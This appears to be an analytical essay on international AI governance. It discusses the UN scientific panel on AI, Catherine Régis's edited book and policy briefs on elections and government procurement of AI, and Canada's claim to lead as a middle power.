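The preliminary report covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety, and finds that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel considers the evidence on AI's economic and environmental effects too uneven for firm conclusions.

The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report presents a smoothed consensus and states only that "no member endorses every point". They want it to set out competing views, with the evidence for each and a measure of confidence. This would be more honest, and more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing an uncertain harm.

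They also object that the report, like the research of some prominent members, gives most attention to the newest models and catastrophic risk, and less to the harms of AI already in use. The security-test breach that prompted the September warning makes this emphasis easier to defend, but the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its topics. The same critics think the panel neglects existing instruments such as the EU's AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

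Even the definition of AI is disputed. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The panel describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that this wording hides developers' responsibility and will carry over into policy. He acknowledges that the report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. His worry is still reasonable, because the WHO's experience suggests that governments readily adopt shared definitions.

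### How close governments should be

The panel's formal links with politics are now fairly clear. Its co-chairs may report to the General Assembly up to twice a year, and governments receive its annual findings at the Dialogue. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the preliminary report came out, so ministries had little time to study the report before they discussed it.

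Bengio and Ressa have kept policy recommendations out of the panel's work. According to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), Bengio said that recommendations would politicise and "pollute" the work. But a warning can come close to a recommendation. In the UN's announcement of the report, Ressa warned that humanity would miss AI's gains if the world stayed on its present course. She didn't name a policy, but few readers would take this as neutral.

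Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, makes a reasonable case for giving governments more say, arguing that they accept scientific bodies that respond to their priorities and understand national conditions. At the IPCC, governments help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. During the talks on the UN panel, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Global North states strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

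Oweke also sees a danger in too much involvement. Approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more political, and Tucker and colleagues regard line-by-line approval of its summaries as the most serious problem for its independence. The Oxford voting rule would stop a single state from blocking a report, but any 14 states in a council of 40 could still block one, and a bloc of that size is easy to imagine on a subject like surveillance.

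States already have some influence over the panel. They appoint its members, three of them fund it, and their Dialogue sets its deadlines. Oweke reports that member states did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, yet that office now coordinates it, with staff from UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues still want a firewall between the two, because the office has its own policy aims. They also want donors to pay into a common pool.

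The resolution offers little guidance on this. According to Oweke, states couldn't agree on detailed principles and left the panel's leadership to write its rules of procedure. Régis's summary records no preference between keeping the panel at a distance from governments and having it work more closely with them. Her WHO research suggests that some contact is necessary, since findings have no effect on a ministry that is unaware of them.

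### Military AI

The panel may not study military AI. The restriction became explicit in a negotiating draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final resolution applies it to both the panel and the Dialogue, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons. The restriction probably made agreement easier, but Régis deplored it in her talk and spoke of the international community's apparent "powerlessness" in this area.

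States discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. Talks began in Geneva in 2014, and a group of government experts has met on the subject since 2017. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

The subject has a forum, but the length of the talks gives some support to Régis's choice of word. Anyone drafting rules would need evidence on how reliably autonomous systems identify targets and how well people can supervise them. The UN panel could collect this evidence if its mandate did not forbid it.

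## The place of the Global South and of Canada

In 2021, Mila and UNESCO put out a global call for contributions on AI governance. Régis edited the resulting book with Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila and the computer scientist Golnoosh Farnadi. It is her largest project on who takes part in global AI governance, though most of its arguments come from other contributors.

### Missing Links in AI Governance

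*Missing Links in AI Governance* (Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi, 2023) collects 18 of the submissions, from academics, civil society groups, innovators and policymakers. In their introduction, the editors don't say how many proposals they received or how they chose among them. Each editor also co-wrote a chapter. Régis wrote hers with Nathalie Voarino, on conflicts between ethical principles when governments use AI in a pandemic.

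The editors want to move the discussion from what people already know about AI to what they do not know, which explains the book's title. They also want to make room for "opposing, novel and nuanced views". They call for global and inclusive conversations so that AI leaves no one behind, but they propose no new rule or institution. They describe the book as far from exhaustive.

They also say less about the Global South than the global call might suggest. The English introduction credits two authors, Png and Mbayo, with showing how AI governance can take account of diverse voices, including those from the South. The table of contents doesn't list Mbayo, and the French edition, *Angles morts de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2023), names only Png.

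Marie-Therese Png, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute when the book came out, doubts that inclusion achieves much by itself. She borrows the phrase "paradox of participation" for cases where organisers invite excluded groups but the harm to those groups continues. A small country may send an official to every meeting on AI ethics while companies test unfinished products on its citizens. Png cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies.

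She therefore judges inclusion by whether it redistributes resources, control of the agenda and the power to decide. Many of the obstacles she lists are practical. Organisers often hold meetings by invitation and in English, they expect civil society groups to advise them for free, and large technology companies can outspend everyone else. She wants Southern governments, companies and civil society to have formal roles. She also wants AI governance to cover subjects that Northern debates about bias and transparency tend to leave out, such as patents, the mining of metals for hardware, and the conditions of workers who label training data.

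Png recognises that including a government in international talks does not ensure that its people are represented. In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission successfully challenged the government's national identity system in court on grounds of privacy and discrimination. If the government alone had represented Kenya in international talks on digital identity, these critics would have gone unheard.

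Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, an American research and advocacy group, contribute a chapter on third-party audits, which offer excluded groups a way to gain influence without a seat. In these audits, someone with no contract with a company checks its AI system against set criteria. Such auditors can publish unfavourable findings, but they often have little access to the system and risk retaliation. One audit found that facial recognition was less accurate for some people depending on their gender and skin colour. Raji and her colleagues credit it with leading IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to suspend sales of the technology to police. They ask governments to protect auditors in law, accredit them and oblige organisations to disclose the AI systems they use.

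Valmaine Toki and Andelka Phillips contributed a chapter on the risks and opportunities of AI for Indigenous rights. In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, Miole and Park (2026) ask for Indigenous authority, not just a right to be consulted, over how developers use Indigenous data, languages and knowledge.

Civil society groups were still making demands like Png's in 2026. According to CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue* (2026), the African digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative asked for money as well as invitations in a March statement for the UN's Global Dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* also calls for groups, especially those from outside the rich countries, to have a part in setting agendas and making decisions.

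The book's promotion shows how hard it is to include the Global South. The Internet Governance Forum's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2022) lists three speakers for a workshop on the book at the forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy. Régis and Farnadi both appear under the "Western European and Others" group, and the third speaker worked for UNESCO.

Régis's own statements on the subject are brief. In an interview that Brooks published for CIFAR, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024), she gave four reasons for coordinating across borders: to limit market concentration, agree on common red lines, protect human rights and reduce "the AI divide". She did not define the divide or say what rich countries should give up to narrow it. Régis published Png's programme of redistribution but did not write it, so it would be wrong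 to treat it as her answer to these questions.

### The Global Policy Briefs

Her co-written policy briefs are more specific. Since 2024 Régis and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, have led the Global Policy Briefs on AI. For each brief they bring experts to Rome for a week in December, and the group agrees on four actions to recommend to policymakers. IVADO staff support the writing. All the funders that the University of Ottawa names for the first two briefs are Canadian.

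Most of the briefs' authors have affiliations in the Global North. Two of the first brief's seven authors work in the Global South, Juan David Gutiérrez in Bogotá and Carlos Affonso Souza in Rio de Janeiro. Of the second brief's eight authors, only Souza lists a university there. The count rises to two if it includes Rachel Adams, who holds a post at Cambridge but also runs the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation based in South Africa. IVADO's *Governing with AI* (2026) describes the second group as representing five regions, including Africa and Asia. Affiliation is a crude measure, since a scholar at a Northern university may know the South well, but it indicates whose institutions gain experience and contacts from the work.

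The translations cover more of the Global South than the author lists do. The second brief is available in eight languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin, all widely spoken in Nigeria. The first also has a Pidgin edition, *AI for Inside Ballot Box* (2025), and the organisers launched a Spanish version. Translation makes the advice easier for officials to use but doesn't involve them in drafting it.

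The first brief, *AI in the Ballot Box* (Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, 2025), proposes an international unit of experts called the International AI Electoral Trustkeepers. If a recording of a candidate plotting fraud appeared two days before a vote, and the electoral commission had nobody who could tell whether it was genuine, the Trustkeepers could send a rapid-response team and monitor the situation. States would also help one another collect evidence that courts can use, as they already do against cybercrime. Toronto Metropolitan University's *When AI meets the ballot box*, which quotes the co-author Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, presents the unit as help for countries that lack technical know-how.

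The proposal would build on existing bodies. The UN's Electoral Assistance Division, which helps member states run elections, could take on AI specialists, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes could train the Trustkeepers and send them on missions. AI and platform companies could provide expertise when needed.

The plan seems well suited to interference from abroad. Romania's foreign intelligence service reported that Russia had used AI-generated content and fake accounts, and the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election. The plan fits less well where the government is a party to the dispute. In Gabon in 2023, recordings that allegedly featured two opposition figures surfaced near the end of the campaign. The president accused the opposition of planning an uprising, and the opposition called the recordings an "infamous use of AI". Régis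 and colleagues don't say whether an opposition party could call in the Trustkeepers or only a government could, which might have determined whether the Trustkeepers came to Gabon.

The second brief, *Governing with AI* (2026), covers governments as customers. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues observe that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, control the computing power, cloud services, language models and expertise that public bodies need, and also set the terms of use. A ministry may use a system to decide who receives welfare but have no right to inspect it. Régis and her colleagues expect small countries to suffer most, because they have limited regulatory capacity and little presence where international standards are written.

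The brief's main remedy is for governments to buy AI systems together. They would pool their demand, as some did for vaccines, and negotiate for terms that none could get alone: the right to audit a system, information about its training data, documentation of how the model behaves, and the ability to take their data to another supplier. Once several governments insist on a clause, a vendor can no longer dismiss it as non-standard. The brief also recommends that governments share tools, model licences and evaluation reports. It particularly encourages Southern countries to set up joint support teams to help ministries choose AI systems, run trials and withdraw systems that fail.

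Vaccines are an awkward precedent, though, because a buyers' alliance improves the terms of a purchase but leaves the technology with the seller. Png points out in the earlier book that rich countries blocked the suspension of COVID-19 vaccine patents that poorer countries wanted so that more factories could make the vaccines.

The authors prefer that governments use a mix of suppliers and systems they can replace, rather than build everything themselves. They warn that self-sufficiency would slow innovation, cut governments off from advanced systems and create new points of failure. One example of the approach they prefer is X-Road, a data-exchange system led by Estonia that lets public bodies query one another's databases without a proprietary platform. Twenty countries use it, including Finland, Ukraine and Japan.

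### Canada's claim to lead

Canada is a rich country with many of the same dependencies as the Global South. According to *Souveraineté en IA* (2026), from the research arm of the Canadian bank RBC, about 85% of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure goes to three American companies. Canada's strength is research. The C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Toronto think tank, ranks it second in the world for top-tier AI researchers but only 20th among OECD countries for AI adoption in 2023.

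Régis made her clearest statement on Canadian leadership in the December 2024 interview, after CIFAR named her and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-directors of a new research programme. The programme belongs to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government had created the month before. Some answers in the interview are joint, but Régis spoke for herself about Canada's opportunity. She said the country's "global reputation for responsible AI leadership" put it in a good position to help the world understand and reduce AI risks, and cited its part in creating GPAI in 2020 as evidence.

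That example is weaker than it looks, because GPAI had no binding powers and was already merging with the OECD's work on AI. It shows that Canada can bring governments together, but much less clearly that those governments then did anything differently.

The research programme has limits of the same kind. It had $27 million in federal funding and no regulatory authority, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). It offered grants of about $100,000 for a year and up to $700,000 for networks of researchers working on longer problems. The co-directors chose to start with known and emerging harms, such as deepfakes and breaches of privacy, and to set aside longer-term existential risk for the time being. In the same month, Amazon's chief executive told analysts to expect capital spending of around US$25 billion a quarter. At that rate, Amazon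 would spend the equivalent of the programme's whole budget in less than two hours.

Régis called the gap between private and public money "certainly a challenge" and saw no easy solution, but argued that it would widen further unless Canada and other countries paid for independent research. She also hoped that the Canadian work would help researchers elsewhere. The programme generally intends to make its results public, so a regulator in Nairobi could use a test developed in Montréal without paying for it. In November 2025 CIFAR announced a research network on linguistic inequality in AI safety, a subject of interest to countries whose languages the main models handle badly.

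The programme connects to other countries through the institute. When Canada founded the institute, it also joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which national institutes work together on AI risks. Régis expected collaboration with the other institutes to speed up Canadian research and contribute it to global projects. Papernot spoke of cooperation with "like-minded countries", which describes the network fairly well. Its ten founding members included only one African country, Kenya, and did not include China or India. If the network trained the Electoral Trustkeepers, as the first policy brief suggests, many of the countries the Trustkeepers were meant to help would have no say in the training.

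Canada was in a poor position to lead by example because its AI bill had just died in Parliament. It signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in February 2025, but signing alone does not bind a state to a treaty.

*From AI Research Leader to AI Startup Nation* (2025), which IVADO lists among Régis's recent contributions, treats Canada's problem as commercial. It summarises a discussion among investors and company founders, led by Ann-Frances Cameron of HEC Montréal. Régis sat on the editorial committee that reviewed the text, so it is poor evidence of her views on business policy. According to IVADO's *Canada's AI Startup Future* (2025), the paper argues that Canada's excellent research produces too few companies. Researchers have little incentive to commercialise their work, government procurement is complicated, large Canadian firms prefer established foreign vendors, and startups struggle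 to raise money. The proposed remedies include tax relief for computing costs and a special route into government contracts for Canadian startups.

### The middle-power argument

A middle power is a state such as Canada that has influence but cannot set global terms alone. Support for middle powers acting together has grown as trust in Washington has fallen. Policy Magazine's *Canada's AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change* argues that Canada can no longer combine support for international rules with closeness to the United States, because the Trump administration rejects centralised international authority over AI. In June 2026, BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that some of the experts thought Canada could lead.

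Ottawa has taken some steps in this direction. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good?* mentions a joint declaration with Germany and the launch of a Sovereign Technology Alliance. The federal strategy of June 2026, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, followed consultations with more than 11,000 Canadians. Its themes include technological sovereignty and international partnerships, according to IVADO's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026).

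Régis seems to have said little about middle powers specifically. Prud'homme made the argument about them at the Montréal workshop, and IVADO lists no publication by Régis on the subject. Her remarks on Canada's reputation are compatible with that argument. But leading without the United States is a different task from leading alongside it, and she made those remarks before Donald Trump returned to office, when the two countries had just joined the same network of safety institutes.

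One objection to her wish for wide participation is that it takes time, as recruiting the UN panel did. The delay is real but easy to exaggerate. The talks on autonomous weapons have probably dragged on more because of American and Russian resistance than because of the number of small states taking part. A coalition of a dozen like-minded countries could move faster, but it could also shut out much of the Global South. Régis wants both broad inclusion and Canadian leadership, so she needs to say which matters more when they conflict, but she has not done so.

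The other main objection is that a seat gives a country neither computing power nor leverage. In February 2026 India became the first country in the Global South to host the global AI summit, which drew 250,000 participants, but the resulting text was voluntary. In September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported. No middle power can force the two countries to include it. Canada and Kenya will have to live with any limits the two agree on for the most capable models, and a declaration by all the other countries will not substitute for an agreement if the two fail to reach one.

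The best reply is that smaller states can still do useful work without an invitation. They can produce evidence, since testing a model costs far less than training one, but they need access, which the developers control. Papernot suggested at the 2025 webinar that cryptography could help by shifting the cost of checking a system from regulators to its developer, though a government would still need to be able to insist on the check.

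Smaller states can also work on standards, which governments adopt fairly readily, judging by the WHO's experience. A country with few officials to spare could share a delegation with its neighbours.

Joint procurement probably offers the most leverage, because it gives companies a reason to take buyers' demands seriously. It is more likely to win audit rights than to change what companies build, since accepting an audit clause would hurt a vendor much less than losing a contract. But buyers can bargain only if they can go elsewhere, and that threat is not yet very credible when three American firms take most of Canada's cloud spending. Canada would also have to open joint contracts to its partners' companies, which is hard to combine with the special route for Canadian startups that the 2025 paper recommends.
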